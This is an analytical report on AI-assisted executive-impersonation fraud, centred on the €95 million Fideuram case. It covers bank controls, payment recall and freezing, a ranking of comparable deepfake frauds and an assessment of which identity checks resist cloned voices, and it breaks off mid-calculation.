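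Before releasing the payment, the company's bank compares the names with sanctions lists and uses software to look for anything unusual, such as a new payee, an unfamiliar country or a very large sum. If something looks wrong, the bank can hold the payment and phone the customer. In executive-impersonation fraud, however, the person who answers will probably confirm the payment, because the company really did order it.

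The law also treats such a payment differently from a theft by hackers. Daminelli and Fiorito (2025) distinguish payments made without the account holder's consent from payments made by a manipulated payer. In the EU, a bank must generally refund an unauthorised payment, but a company that authorised the payment usually has no right to a refund and must try to recover the money from wherever it went.

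When an ordinary company sends €8 million to a stranger, its bank might question the transfer. Fideuram was paying from its own treasury and was both the customer and the bank, so there may have been no outsider to check the transfers on the sending side, unless another part of the Intesa group processed them. The first outside institution known to have questioned them was Banco BPI, which was receiving some of the money.

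### Why a second approver may not help

Dual approval is designed to catch false requests that come from below or from outside. In executive-impersonation fraud, the deceived person is often senior to everyone who handles the payment. The second approver confirms that the order came from the boss but does not check whether someone has deceived the boss. With the paperwork attached and the right signatures, the payment can pass every check even though the deal does not exist.

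A second approver helps only by judging the request separately. The chance that a false request gets past two people is:

P(both approve) = P(first approves) × P(second approves, given that the first did)

Suppose each approver would let through one false request in ten. If they judge independently, both will approve one in a hundred. But if the second person asks only whether the first gave the order, the last term in the formula is 1, and the fraud succeeds one time in ten, as it would with no second approver. Adding a third or fourth person who asks the same question makes no difference. Real companies are presumably between these extremes, and the chairman's involvement pushes them towards the worse one, since few employees would reject his request as readily as a junior colleague's.

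Secrecy removes much of the remaining protection from the second check, because an approver who believes the deal is confidential can ask only the person who gave the order about it.

Someone familiar with bank takeovers might have doubted the Fideuram story. According to Williams, the fake Carlo Messina said that Intesa was urgently buying an international bank. A buyer usually needs permission from financial supervisors to take control of a bank, and getting it takes months. A treasury official could reasonably have asked to see that permission or the board's decision. The fraudsters might have forged those too, as they had forged the power of attorney, but the official could then have called the supervisor to check the permission.

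### What is known about Fideuram's own controls

Very little is public about how the payments were approved. Fideuram has not published its approval limits or said who entered and released the transfers. It is also unclear whether anyone outside the finance department had to approve them, or whether the bank's software flagged any before they were sent.

Under the Bank of Italy's governance rules, a bank's chairman leads the board in a non-executive role and should not perform management functions, even informally, because running the business is the chief executive's job. An instruction from Molesini, the chairman, to send €95 million should therefore have raised questions about his authority as well as about the deal.

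The WhatsApp message that the head of finance reportedly received may have been the fraudsters' way around this problem, if it was in the name of Fideuram's own chief executive. The head of finance would then have thought that the chief executive, who could order such payments, had approved them and that Molesini was only passing on the details.

The first transfer was €4.98 million. The fraudsters may have chosen that amount to stay below a €5 million limit, or because an uneven sum looks more like a real price. If Fideuram had such a limit, it did not hold them back for long, since the next day's transfers were larger on average.

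It is unclear whether Fideuram's staff followed the bank's rules. If they did, the rules allowed one deceived person to send out €95 million. If they did not, the rules may have been adequate and staff may have broken them because of the chairman's rank, in which case stricter rules alone would not have helped. Reuters reported that prosecutors decided not to investigate any Fideuram executive, but that decision does not show whether the controls were good enough.

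### The payee-name check

Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a check called verification of payee. Before the customer authorises a euro transfer, the customer's bank sends the payee's name and account number to the receiving bank, which compares the name with the account holder's. The customer then sees whether the names match, nearly match or do not match. If they nearly match, the customer also sees the account holder's real name. The customer can still send the money whatever the result.

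The name check was in force when Fideuram sent the money, but it might not have applied even to the Portuguese payments, although Portugal is in the euro area. The rules exempt transfers through large-value payment systems such as T2, which the euro area's central banks run and banks often use for sums of this size. Companies can also decline the check when they submit many payments as a single file. The reports on Fideuram do not specify how it sent the money or whether anyone saw the result of a name check.

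It does not cover payments to mainland China or Hong Kong, because the sending and receiving banks must both be in the EU, so it did not apply to Fideuram's four payments to Hong Kong. Some banks offer similar checks for payments to other countries, but EU law does not require them.

Verification of payee would probably have found nothing wrong even if it had covered all eleven transfers. The receiving bank checks whether the name the customer enters matches the name on the account. This helps when a fraudster poses as a company's regular supplier and provides new bank details, because the account belongs to someone else. At Fideuram, the fraudsters supplied both the company names and the account numbers. Williams reports that the first payment went to an account of a Portuguese company called Vertentarticulada, and that the Hong Kong payments went to a company called Goldspring. If the payment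 instructions gave those names, they would have matched the accounts, and the check does not establish whether a company has anything to sell.

### Two other Italian banks

Milan prosecutors are investigating two other frauds in which bank staff approved payments. In the larger case, a bank manager authorised the payments in May 2026. BusinessOnline's *Altre 2 banche sono state truffate per 26 mln* (2026) reports that they totalled more than €23.8 million and that she had received messages from an email address that seemed to belong to a bank employee.

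If the supposed sender was an ordinary colleague, this would still be business email compromise, but it may not have been executive impersonation in the strict sense. The fraudsters would also have defeated dual approval differently than at Fideuram, where they deceived a real person at the top, whose genuine order then went to the finance department. Here they may have impersonated the employee who prepares a payment, leaving the manager as the only real person to approve it. The public accounts don't make clear whether the bank's procedures required anyone else to sign.

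The money moved between Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain. A Milan judge, Sara Cipolla, ordered a seizure that blocked part of it at a bank in Barcelona. Il Giornale says this part was recovered, but BusinessOnline calls it blocked and adds that reports differ on how much the authorities secured.

The victim was probably Banca Ifis, a bank that lends mainly to businesses. The identification comes from one newspaper, Corriere della Sera, which named the bank in a headline. Zazoom Social News' *Truffa Fideuram le frodi digitali in crescita del 76%* (2026) reproduces that headline and the opening lines of the report. Corriere also broke the Fideuram story and seems to have good sources in the Milan courts. But three days later, BusinessOnline noted that the bank's name had not been officially confirmed and advised against treating it as established.

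The other case involves about €2 million from a smaller bank, which the reports do not name. The authorities recovered part of the money in Croatia. Barbara Benzi, one of the two prosecutors in the Fideuram inquiry, is also handling this case, while Enrico Pavone is in charge of the €24 million case. In late September, prosecutors were treating all three inquiries as unconnected.

Il Giornale reports that voice cloning was central to both cases, but BusinessOnline notes that not every source says a cloned voice was used in both. The clearest published detail about the €24 million case is the email address, and an email that seemed to come from inside the bank could have been enough without a cloned voice.

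It is hard to say whether three cases in one city amount to a trend. Fabi, an Italian bank workers' union, calculates from police data that the value of digital fraud in Italy rose from €152 million to €269 million, according to Corriere's report. Fideuram's gross loss is more than a third of the higher figure, so one or two large cases could produce most of such an increase. The same report cites a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, in which 74% of companies said that frauds of this type had targeted their directors in 2025, up from 63% in 2024. The survey covers attempts, most of which presumably failed.

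### Recalling and freezing a payment

When a bank realises it has sent money to fraudsters, it asks the receiving bank to return it, a request called a recall. Recalls of international payments usually go over Swift, the messaging network banks use to instruct one another. If the payment is still passing through intermediary banks, one of them may be able to stop it. Once it has reached the fraudsters' account, the sending bank can't simply take it back.

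For ordinary euro transfers within Europe, the banks' common rules allow a recall for fraud up to 13 months after the payment and give the receiving bank 15 working days to answer. These time limits suit honest disputes between banks better than fraud, because a fraudster may empty the account by the same afternoon.

If the receiving bank returns the money and its customer, the account holder, turns out to be entitled to it, the bank may have to pay the customer as well. It may therefore ask the customer to consent to the return, ask the sending bank to promise to cover any claim, or wait for a court order.

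The receiving bank can freeze the money, but according to Il Post, this works only if the bank hears about the fraud promptly and the money is still in the account. The bank also reports its suspicions to the country's financial intelligence unit, which collects reports of possible money laundering. In the EU, that unit can suspend a transaction for a limited time while investigators decide whether to seek a court order.

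Police can help pass on the warning. Interpol runs a system called I-GRIP, through which police in one country can ask police in another to stop a suspicious payment. The police who receive the request have to use their own country's powers, as Interpol does not freeze the money itself. The FBI has a similar procedure for American victims, called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. It normally covers foreign transfers of at least $50,000 that were sent within the last 72 hours and for which the bank has already sent a recall.

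Court orders last longer but take longer to obtain. In most of the EU, a freezing order issued by a judge in one country is valid in another. In urgent cases, the authorities that receive it have 48 hours to decide whether to recognise it and another 48 hours to carry it out. Eurojust can help prosecutors find the right office and agree on who does what. An EU freezing order does not bind a bank in Hong Kong or Singapore, where prosecutors must ask the local authorities for legal assistance, which often takes months.

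Fideuram used the first of these routes for the Hong Kong payments. Freezing the money in Portugal required both an administrative block at Banco BPI and, about three months after the transfers, a court order. The block probably mattered most, because without it the fraudsters could have emptied the account in February, and the court order in May would have come too late.

### Why hours matter

An ordinary euro transfer arrives by the end of the next working day, but an instant transfer arrives within ten seconds at any hour. Euro-area banks have had to offer instant transfers since October 2025. Fraudsters can use them to send stolen money from the first account to several others before anyone at the victim's company notices a problem.

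Each further transfer makes the money harder to recover. The first receiving bank can tell investigators where the money went, but someone must then contact the next bank, which may be in another country with different rules. Splitting a payment among five accounts creates five trails to follow. In the €24 million case, at least three of the four places the money reportedly passed through were outside the EU, where an Italian freezing order would not have taken effect automatically.

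The missing Fideuram money passed through Malta and the Netherlands before being converted into bitcoin, according to the headline of Zazoom Social News' *Frode da 95 milioni a Fideuram indagato un 48enne israeliano* (2026). The company that runs a trading platform can usually freeze cryptocurrency held there. Once the owner moves it to a private wallet, only someone with the wallet's secret key can spend it, and there is no bank to receive a recall request. The companies behind some cryptocurrencies can freeze individual holdings, but bitcoin has no such company.

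Investigators can still trace money after it is converted to bitcoin, because bitcoin transactions are public. They can follow the coins from wallet to wallet and wait for someone to move them to a platform that records its customers' names.

The Milan investigators reached their only identified suspect, a 48-year-old Israeli citizen, by tracing the money. By Williams's account, they traced at least $4,260 to an online casino account in his name. That is about one ten-thousandth of the missing money, and they still have to establish whether he controlled the account. A man with the same name received 43 months in prison in a 2018 American case for his part in a gang that posed as company executives and invented secret takeovers. Williams treats the two as the same person but cautions that the earlier conviction proves nothing about Fideuram. Sky TG24 suggested that the name on the casino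 account might be false, in which case someone could have used the convicted man's name.

### How much money comes back

In 2024 the FBI used the Financial Fraud Kill Chain in 3,020 cases. Victims had sent $848.4 million, and banks put holds on $561.6 million of it. The FBI calls this a success rate of 66%, down from 71% in 2023. By the same measure, the rate for Fideuram was about 58%, counting the money from Hong Kong and the money frozen in Portugal.

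Those percentages make recovery look more likely than it is for a typical victim. The FBI calculates them only from cases in which it started the procedure, and it is more likely to do so when the victim has reported the fraud quickly. In the same year, the FBI received 21,442 complaints of business email compromise, with losses of about $2.8 billion. Even if all the money held had come from that type of fraud, it would equal only about a fifth of those losses. Money that is held may also not be returned, and the success rate doesn't show how much the victims eventually received.

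Interpol reported in September 2025 that police in 40 countries and territories had recovered $439 million during a five-month operation against online fraud. That total covers many kinds of fraud. Calculating a recovery rate would also require the amount stolen in the same cases.

Stolen money can sometimes be recovered even when the fraud is reported late. In July 2024, a Singapore commodity firm sent $42.3 million to an account in Timor-Leste because of an email that appeared to come from a supplier. It discovered the fraud four days later, when the real supplier asked for its money. Singapore's police sought help through I-GRIP, and the authorities in Timor-Leste found and held $39 million. They later arrested several suspects and recovered more than $2 million more.

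The Singapore firm took longer than Fideuram to notice the fraud but lost a much smaller share of the money it sent. The fraudsters had left most of it in one account for days, perhaps because such a large sum was hard to move out of a small country's banks without attracting attention. The people who received Fideuram's money in Portugal moved about three-quarters of it before the rest was blocked.

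## Whether the Fideuram fraud is the largest of its kind

A fraud is comparable to Fideuram's if the money came from one organisation, the fraudsters imitated a real senior person or a real adviser (such as a lawyer), someone has reported the use of AI, and the amount comes from a named or official source. Of the comparable frauds known by early December 2026, Fideuram's had by far the largest gross loss and probably also the largest net loss, though by a much smaller margin.

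The Fideuram case itself barely meets the last condition, because the bank has confirmed nothing and the official source, the Milan seizure decree, is public mainly through Williams's article.

The condition about AI requires only a report that fraudsters used it, rather than proof. Victims and police almost never publish a recording, so a stricter test would leave very few cases to compare.

### Cases that do not count

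Investment and romance scams can involve deepfakes and very large sums, but they don't involve an employee sending an organisation's money on a superior's orders, so their totals don't show how much a company can lose that way. Thousands of people may lose money to a fake video of a billionaire recommending a trading platform, and the total depends largely on how many people see it. A romance scammer may use a false face to keep one person paying for months.

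Some other frauds come closer in size. In 2021 fraudsters in China took the equivalent of $75 million through fake tax invoices, according to SC Media, which cites the South China Morning Post. That is more than the Arup loss and the 2020 Hong Kong loss combined. But the fraudsters used their deepfakes to get past the government's facial recognition systems, not to deceive an employee by impersonating an executive.

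The ranking excludes the Singapore businessman who joined a call with a fake prime minister in May 2026 because he was a private individual. OECD's *Singapore Businessman Scammed via Deepfake Impersonation of Government Officials* (2026) cites a loss of 15.3 million Malaysian ringgit (about $4 million), too small to affect the top of the ranking.

In a Swiss case, fraudsters used a voice altered to sound like a trusted business partner to persuade an entrepreneur in the canton of Schwyz, over two weeks of phone calls, to send money to Asia. The case is harder to compare because Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions* gives the loss only as "several million Swiss francs", and it is unclear whether the money belonged to him or to a company. Still, on any ordinary reading of "several", the loss was well below Arup's.

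The Milan case of about €24 million could eventually rank close to Arup. Il Giornale reports that voice cloning was central to it, but it isn't yet clear whether the fraudsters impersonated a senior person.

### The ranking

The table converts each loss at roughly the exchange rate of the time. For Fideuram, it uses the rate in Reuters' September 2026 report, about $1.14 to the euro.

| Year | Victim | Method | Gross loss | Net loss | Evidence of AI |
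|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Fideuram | WhatsApp messages, a lawyer's voice by phone, forged papers | €95 million ($108 million) | €36–39.5 million ($41–45 million), counting frozen money as recovered | Weak to moderate: unnamed sources, no published recording |
| 2020 | Hong Kong branch of a Japanese company | A director's voice by phone, emails from a lawyer | about €31 million ($35 million) | Unknown | Moderate: Emirati investigators' finding, relayed in a US filing |
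| 2024 | Arup | A fake video meeting | about €24 million ($25.6 million) | Probably all of it | Strong: police and the company |
| 2024–2026 | British financial technology company | A chief executive's voice or image, false lawyers | about €10 million ($11.6 million) | Unknown | Moderate: US indictment, not yet tested at trial |
| 2024 | Hong Kong trading company | A fake video call | nearly €0.5 million (about $0.5 million) | Unknown | Moderate: police |
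| 2025 | Singapore finance director's company | A false lawyer and a fake video call | about €0.46 million ($0.5 million) | None, if frozen money is returned | Moderate: police |
| 2019 | British energy firm | A chief executive's voice by phone | €0.22 million ($0.24 million) | Unknown | Weak: the insurer |

Fideuram's gross loss is clearly the largest. It sent the fraudsters about three times as much as the Hong Kong branch did in 2020 and about four times as much as Arup did. No plausible correction to the exchange rates would change that ranking.

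Il Post's headline calls the case a €36 million fraud, using the net loss. Comparing that figure with Arup's gross loss would make Fideuram's loss seem only about one and a half times as large.

The comparison is much closer for net losses. On the lowest estimate, Fideuram is missing €36 million, or about $41 million. Nobody has published how much of the $35 million from the 2020 case came back, but Fideuram's net loss is larger even if the Hong Kong branch recovered nothing.

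Fideuram's lead could disappear if investigators recovered another €5 million or so of its money, which might make the two net losses about equal. American prices have also risen by roughly a quarter since January 2020, so $35 million then was worth about $44 million in 2026. That would put the 2020 case slightly ahead of Fideuram's lowest figure, again assuming that none of the earlier money came back.

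Fideuram's net loss exceeds the 2020 loss by more if the money frozen in Portugal still counts as lost. It would then be about €52.6 million ($60 million), well above the 2020 figure even after adjusting for inflation.

Arup's net loss is probably close to its gross loss. PurpleSec's *Arup Deepfake* reports that, as of early 2025, the money was still unrecovered and police had announced no arrests. The article is not an ideal source, because PurpleSec is a security company and the article puts all 15 transfers on a single day, while The Standard reported that they were spread over a week. But Arup's accounts put the damage at more than the sum stolen, which would be odd if much of the money had been recovered.

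The ranking would also change if it required stronger evidence that AI was used. Nobody outside the case has been able to examine the cloned voice in the Fideuram fraud, and if the caller turned out to be a human mimic, the 2020 case would rank first. Arup's loss is the largest of these for which the victim has publicly confirmed the use of fakes. Its spokesperson told Fortune that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

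No authority seems to have called the Fideuram fraud the largest of its kind. Reuters did not describe it as a record, and il Giornale called it only the biggest of the three frauds under investigation in Milan.

### The $129 million indictment

Reported losses in one other case exceed Fideuram's €95 million. In November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, whom they accuse of using AI to defraud companies of more than $129 million. Police had arrested two of them in Spain and one in Britain between June and September. All three were awaiting extradition, and no court has yet tested the charges.

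The alleged method closely resembles the one at Fideuram. Someone posing as the chief executive asked an employee, usually in accounts, for help with a confidential transaction, then referred the employee to someone posing as a lawyer at a large international firm. Soall mainly played the lawyers, according to *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026). He allegedly kept a handwritten script, titled "Lawyer Call", meant to persuade victims not to talk to their colleagues.

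The $129 million is the total for a series of frauds between July 2024 and February 2026. CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* reports that the group targeted thousands of companies. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists the losses of six victims:

- a British financial technology company, $11,578,474
- a pet food company in Florida, $5,242,747
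- a hospital system in Missouri, $4,829,580
- a mutual fund company in Massachusetts, $4,639,918
- a hospital system in California, $2,968,497
- a bank in Rhode Island, $2,684,580

These add up to about $31.9 million, which leaves about $97 million for all the victims that ABC News does not list. Even if one company had lost all of that, it would have lost less than the $108 million that left Fideuram. Because there were so many targets, the remainder was much more likely spread over several companies.

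*The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks* (Palmer, 2026) calls the British company the hardest hit. That may be true, but the six companies are only examples. A company not among them could have lost more than $11.6 million, and a loss above $35 million would put it second in the table.

It is natural to ask whether Fideuram was one of the unnamed victims. The alleged scheme ended in February 2026, the month of the Fideuram fraud, and Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026) lists Portugal and China among the places where the money went before the group converted it into cryptocurrency. (The $190 million in that headline is in Australian dollars.)

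But Fideuram's gross loss is larger than the unlisted $97 million, so it could be part of the total only if the prosecutors had left out money that Fideuram got back. The suspect in Milan is 48, so he does not appear to be one of the three men charged in New York, who are 41, 42 and 54. The news reports on the two cases do not connect them. The shared script is weak evidence of a link, because fraudsters were using secret deals and false lawyers long before 2024.

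The role of AI is also somewhat unclear. According to ABC News, prosecutors allege that the group used AI to imitate the executives and the lawyers. Palmer thinks the documents don't establish whether the lawyers were deepfakes or just people on the telephone. As in the Maire Tecnimont case, impersonating a lawyer whose voice the employee had never heard would not have required a clone.

### Large frauds without AI

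Three older or less documented frauds show how much a company can lose without any reported use of AI.

Crelan, a Belgian bank, announced in January 2016 that it had lost just over €70 million (about $76 million at the time) to fraud. It had discovered the fraud through an internal audit and said it could cover the loss from its reserves. Crelan gave few details of the method, but the Belgian press described it as CEO fraud.

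FACC, an Austrian maker of aircraft parts, disclosed its own loss in the same month. Someone posing as its chief executive had emailed an employee asking for money for a secret acquisition. The company sent €52.8 million (about $57 million) and stopped €10.9 million of it, which left a net loss of about €42 million. The supervisory board dismissed the real chief executive that May.

Orion, a Luxembourg-based carbon black producer, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in August 2024 that criminals had induced an employee to make several transfers to accounts they controlled. It expected a charge of about $60 million (€55 million) for the unrecovered money. Its gross loss may have been larger, since that figure excludes any money already recovered.

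Fideuram's gross loss is larger than Crelan's, FACC's and the known part of Orion's. After adjusting for inflation, though, it is only slightly larger than Crelan's. Prices in the euro area rose by roughly 30% between early 2016 and early 2026, so Crelan's €70 million loss was equivalent to about €90 million by the time of the Fideuram fraud. Crelan was also a much smaller bank, and it lost the money to an email fraud or something close to one.

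Fideuram's net loss of €36–39.5 million is smaller than FACC's €42 million and Orion's €55 million. It is also smaller than Crelan's €70 million, unless Crelan later recovered a large part of that money. Counting the frozen Portuguese money as lost would put Fideuram's loss above FACC's but still below Orion's.

Fraudsters who impersonate a supplier can cause similar losses. The American company that paid a false supplier in 2015 lost nearly $100 million (roughly €90 million), slightly less than Fideuram's gross loss.

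Orion could still change the ranking of AI frauds too, because its filing did not explain how the criminals persuaded the employee. They may have used only emails, but if an investigation found that they had cloned an executive's voice, Orion would have the second-largest gross loss in the table and, on most counts, the largest net loss.

### What the official figures count

According to PYMNTS's *AI Fraud Now Fakes the Whole Meeting*, the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses above $893 million. Most of those losses did not involve impersonated executives. The FBI classed only $30.3 million, about 3%, as business email compromise, which is less than a third of what Fideuram alone lost.

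The indictment suggests that the $30.3 million figure is far too low. The five American victims listed by ABC News lost a total of about $20.4 million. If all those losses fell in 2025 and the victims mentioned AI in their complaints, the known American victims of one group would account for two-thirds of the national figure. Some of the frauds may have taken place in 2024 or early 2026, but some victims probably did not complain to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, or did not yet know in 2025 that the voice they had heard was artificial.

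Total losses from business email compromise rose by about $250 million in 2025, to just over $3 billion. Resemble AI, which sells both synthetic voices and software for detecting them, summarises a Forbes article that attributes the rise to voice cloning and deepfake video calls. The FBI's figures do not support this well, because even if all $30.3 million of the AI-related losses were new in 2025, they would explain only about an eighth of the increase.

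European statistics are less specific. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, including card fraud, cash withdrawals and transfers. For transfers, banks record whether the criminal placed the order or manipulated the payer into placing it. The second group would include both a chairman deceived by a false chief executive and a pensioner deceived by someone posing as the bank. The categories do not show whether the criminal used AI.

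Private estimates of deepfake fraud are larger and harder to interpret. Palmer cites an analysis by Surfshark, which sells internet privacy software. Surfshark estimated losses of more than $1 billion in 2025, compared with $35 million in 2020. The Hong Kong branch case also involved a loss of $35 million, so that one fraud may account for almost all of the 2020 estimate. If so, part of the apparent growth since then comes from wider press coverage and more willingness to blame AI.

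PYMNTS also cites an estimate by congressional researchers that fewer than 5% of people defrauded with cloned voices report their losses. Multiplying the FBI's total by twenty to account for this would give an unreliable result. Many voice-cloning scams take a few thousand dollars from a frightened relative, who may see little point in going to the police. A company that has lost $10 million has much stronger reasons to report it, because it needs help freezing the money and its insurer will probably require a report.

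### Losses that stay private

A company can report a fraud to the police without telling the public. The press did not report Fideuram's loss for seven months, and might never have done so if a seizure order had not required a Milan judge's signature.

The public knows the names of only two victims in the table, Fideuram and Arup, and in both cases someone else disclosed the loss first. Hong Kong Free Press and other outlets reported the police account of the Arup fraud more than three months before Arup confirmed that it was the victim. The 2020 case came to light because investigators needed records from an American bank.

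Companies have reasons to keep quiet about fraud, since disclosure embarrasses senior people, worries customers and shows other criminals that the company's controls can fail. Listed companies must disclose events important enough to affect their share price, which is how Orion's loss became public. But whether a loss is that important depends on its size relative to the company. Intesa Sanpaolo earned €8.7 billion in 2024, and the €36 million missing from Fideuram is about 0.4% of that. The largest companies can therefore lose the most money without having to tell their shareholders, and their executives can also order the largest payments.

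Even published cases can be hard to find. Information Age reports that, following an order from President Trump, the US Justice Department's announcement of the $129 million indictment uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A search of official announcements for "artificial intelligence" could therefore miss the largest American case.

The same people may also have had other victims. According to the indictment, Hazan boasted of laundering more than $400 million in three years, about three times the amount in the charges. He may have been exaggerating, and some of the money may have come from other kinds of crime. But if the case goes to trial, prosecutors will probably have to describe more of the frauds, and any single loss above $35 million would displace the 2020 case from second place.

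## Which checks on an executive's identity hold up

Companies have stopped several impostors who apparently used cloned voices, and listening for signs of a fake voice seems to have helped little, if at all.

### Attempts that failed

In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The sender mentioned a big acquisition, told the executive to expect a non-disclosure agreement from a lawyer, and said Italy's market regulator and the Milan stock exchange already knew about the deal. The number and profile picture were not the ones Vigna normally used, according to *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024).

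The caller posing as Vigna said he was using a different number because the matter was confidential. He said the deal might run into problems connected with China and required a currency hedge, a transaction that protects against changes in exchange rates. The voice convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent. The executive apologised, said he needed to identify the caller, and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, at which point the caller hung up.

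It is less clear what made the executive ask. In Lepido's account, the executive was already suspicious when he began to hear something slightly mechanical in the voice. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* says instead that odd changes of tone made him suspicious. Lepido's version seems safer because it draws on people familiar with the episode, and because people who already doubt a caller tend to hear faults even in real voices.

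The script was almost the same as the one used at Fideuram nineteen months later. Both involved an unfamiliar number, a foreign complication, a lawyer and a confidentiality agreement. But the Fideuram fraudsters reportedly imitated Carlo Messina only in writing and used the phone for the lawyer, so Molesini never had a chance to question the false Messina by phone.

An attempted fraud against the advertising group WPP became public in May 2024. Fraudsters set up a WhatsApp account with a public photograph of Mark Read, WPP's chief executive, and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting with another senior executive. In the meeting they used a cloned voice and YouTube footage of Read, and impersonated him in the chat window, according to TechInformed's *Ad agency CEO target of deepfake scam*. They asked the executive to set up a new business, hoping to obtain money and personal details.

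Read told colleagues that the attempt had failed, but it is unclear what gave the fraudsters away. Asking the target to set up a business may have made them easier to catch. That takes longer than sending a transfer and normally involves other people, so the target has more chances to mention it to the real chief executive.

At LastPass, a password-management company, the fraudsters failed much earlier. The company published its own account, Kosak's *Attempted Audio Deepfake Call Targets LastPass Employee* (2024), on 10 April 2024. An employee had received calls, texts and a voicemail on WhatsApp from someone posing as the chief executive, Karim Toubba. Futurism quotes the company as saying that the contact was "outside of normal business communication channels" and had many of the marks of a scam, including forced urgency. The employee ignored it and reported it to the security team.

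CPO Magazine's *LastPass Reports Voice Phishing Attempt on Employee Using Audio Deepfake* adds that the messages came at unusual hours and suggests that the fake may have been convincing. The employee didn't need to find a flaw in it. A year later, in IT Brew's *How LastPass preps for the next audio deepfaker* (2025), Toubba and his director of threat intelligence, Alex Cox, explained how the company was preparing for the next attempt. Their advice begins with having approved channels and protecting them.

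The channel a message arrives on is a warning sign only if the real executives don't use it. The use of WhatsApp was the clue that protected LastPass, but it wouldn't alert employees whose chief executive does send instructions that way. Molesini had a number for Messina, and a WhatsApp message from him apparently did not seem strange.

Less is public about failed attempts in 2025 and 2026. EssilorLuxottica did not fall for the call from the false defence minister's office in February 2025, and nobody is known to have been fooled by the Marco Rubio impostor that June. Margaret Cunningham of the security firm Darktrace told Goldman that the Rubio attempt was well made and failed because "it missed the right moment". A US official had called it unsophisticated, so the people who studied it disagree about why it failed. The group in the $129 million indictment allegedly targeted thousands of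 companies. Most of them presumably didn't pay, and an account of how they avoided paying would be more useful than another description of a successful fraud.

### What each check establishes

The times in this table are rough estimates for an executive who is at work and reachable.

| Check | What a pass shows | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the voice | The speaker sounds like the executive | None |
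| Video call | Someone can show the executive's face and produce the voice | 10–30 minutes |
| Personal question | The speaker knows something the executive knows | Under a minute |
| Agreed code word | The speaker knows the secret | Seconds, once agreed |
| Callback | The person who answers has the use of the executive's known line | A few minutes |
| Approval in an authenticated company system | Someone with the executive's login and device approved this payment | Minutes, once set up |
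| Meeting in person | The executive is there and wants the payment made | Hours to days |

In listening tests, people usually accept a cloned voice as the person it copies. A familiar voice on the phone is therefore weak evidence of identity, because the caller could be someone else with a recording and voice-cloning software. People rely on it because recognising a voice takes no effort.

Fraudsters can fake the face on a video call as well as the voice. According to Fortune, an executive at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance revealed in 2022 that scammers had made a "hologram" of him to gain access to project teams. Asking the other person to turn their head or pick up an object should expose a recording like the one the Arup employee apparently saw. The request is less likely to expose software that changes a face during a live call, and such software is likely to improve.

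Who starts a video call matters more than the picture on the screen, which could be identical either way. If an employee calls the chief executive from the company directory, an impostor would need control of the chief executive's account to answer. If the employee instead follows a link sent by a fraudster, the fraudster has chosen everyone in the meeting.

The personal question worked at Ferrari because its answer was recent, private and very hard to guess. An impostor asked "Did we last meet in Rome or Milan?" would have an even chance of guessing correctly. Facts about an executive's family or career are often online. If Vigna had recommended the book in a message, a fraudster who had hijacked his account might have found the title there.

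Genuine executives also get personal questions wrong. A chief executive who recommends many books may not remember which one he recommended to whom, and the employee then has to decide whether to refuse the boss over a memory lapse. It is better to treat a wrong answer as a reason for a callback than as proof of fraud.

Xataka On's *This is a Ferrari executive's method to avoid deepfake scams* calls the Ferrari question a "family password", but a password works differently. People agree on it beforehand, so nobody has to think of a good question under pressure, and an impostor can't find it by researching the executive. However, because the same word is reused, anyone who overhears it can use it. A fraudster can also phone the chief executive posing as the finance director, ask for the word, and then use it to impersonate the chief executive to the finance director. A list of single-use words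 would prevent this reuse, though busy people would probably lose the list.

A callback means ending the contact and calling the supposed sender on a number already on file. BACS, Switzerland's cybersecurity office, explains that internet telephony lets callers display false numbers. However, a fraudster who displays Messina's number does not receive calls to that number.

Callbacks would probably fail most often because the fraudsters supplied the number, like the Belgian one in the Crosetto case. Their number might also be in an email signature, or in company records that somebody recently changed at their request. Ecoblog's *Telefonata dalla tua banca* passes on advice to call back from a different phone as well, in case the first phone is compromised or is an older landline, which can stay connected for a while if the caller doesn't hang up.

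A callback also has to reach the right person, who at Fideuram was Messina, because the story depended on his authority. Molesini already had a number for him, so the check would have taken a few minutes. It would almost certainly have ended the fraud, unless the fraudsters also controlled that line.

When an executive approves a request inside a company system, cryptography confirms their identity, so colleagues don't have to rely on recognizing a voice or face. An expert quoted by Goldman recommends passkeys, which rely on a physical device such as a phone or a small security key. The device holds a secret key that never leaves it. When the executive logs in, the system sends a random number, and the device signs it with the secret key after the executive enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint. A cloned voice can't produce this signature, and the signature is valid only for the genuine site,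 so a fake login page collects nothing that a fraudster can use.

Such a system has other weak points. An executive may give an assistant the device and PIN. A fraudster may use the cloned voice to persuade the IT help desk that the executive has lost a phone and needs a new login. Most importantly, a deceived executive can still approve a payment. If Fideuram had required only Molesini's approval, he would have approved all eleven transfers with a valid key.

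The approval has to come from the person in whose name the request was made. If the payments had needed Messina's approval, he would have seen a request for €95 million that he knew nothing about. A parent company's chief executive doesn't ordinarily approve a subsidiary's payments, so the two companies would have had to arrange this beforehand, at least for requests made in his name.

Meeting in person is the hardest check to fake when the two people know each other. The fake Le Drian relied on a video link to make his silicone mask believable. Meeting a stranger is much less useful, because an accomplice can walk into an office and introduce himself as the lawyer. Meeting also takes time, but the Fideuram transfers went out over three days, and Messina and Molesini could probably have met before the last four payments left.

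### Three confirmations from one source

Multiple checks on an executive's identity reduce the risk of fraud more when they can fail independently. A victim who has received a message, a call and a set of documents may feel that three checks have succeeded, even if the three are not independent.

Suppose a company thinks a request is equally likely to be genuine or fraudulent. It applies three checks. A genuine sender always passes, and a fraudster has a 10% chance of passing each one. With even odds at the start, the chance of fraud after three passes is:

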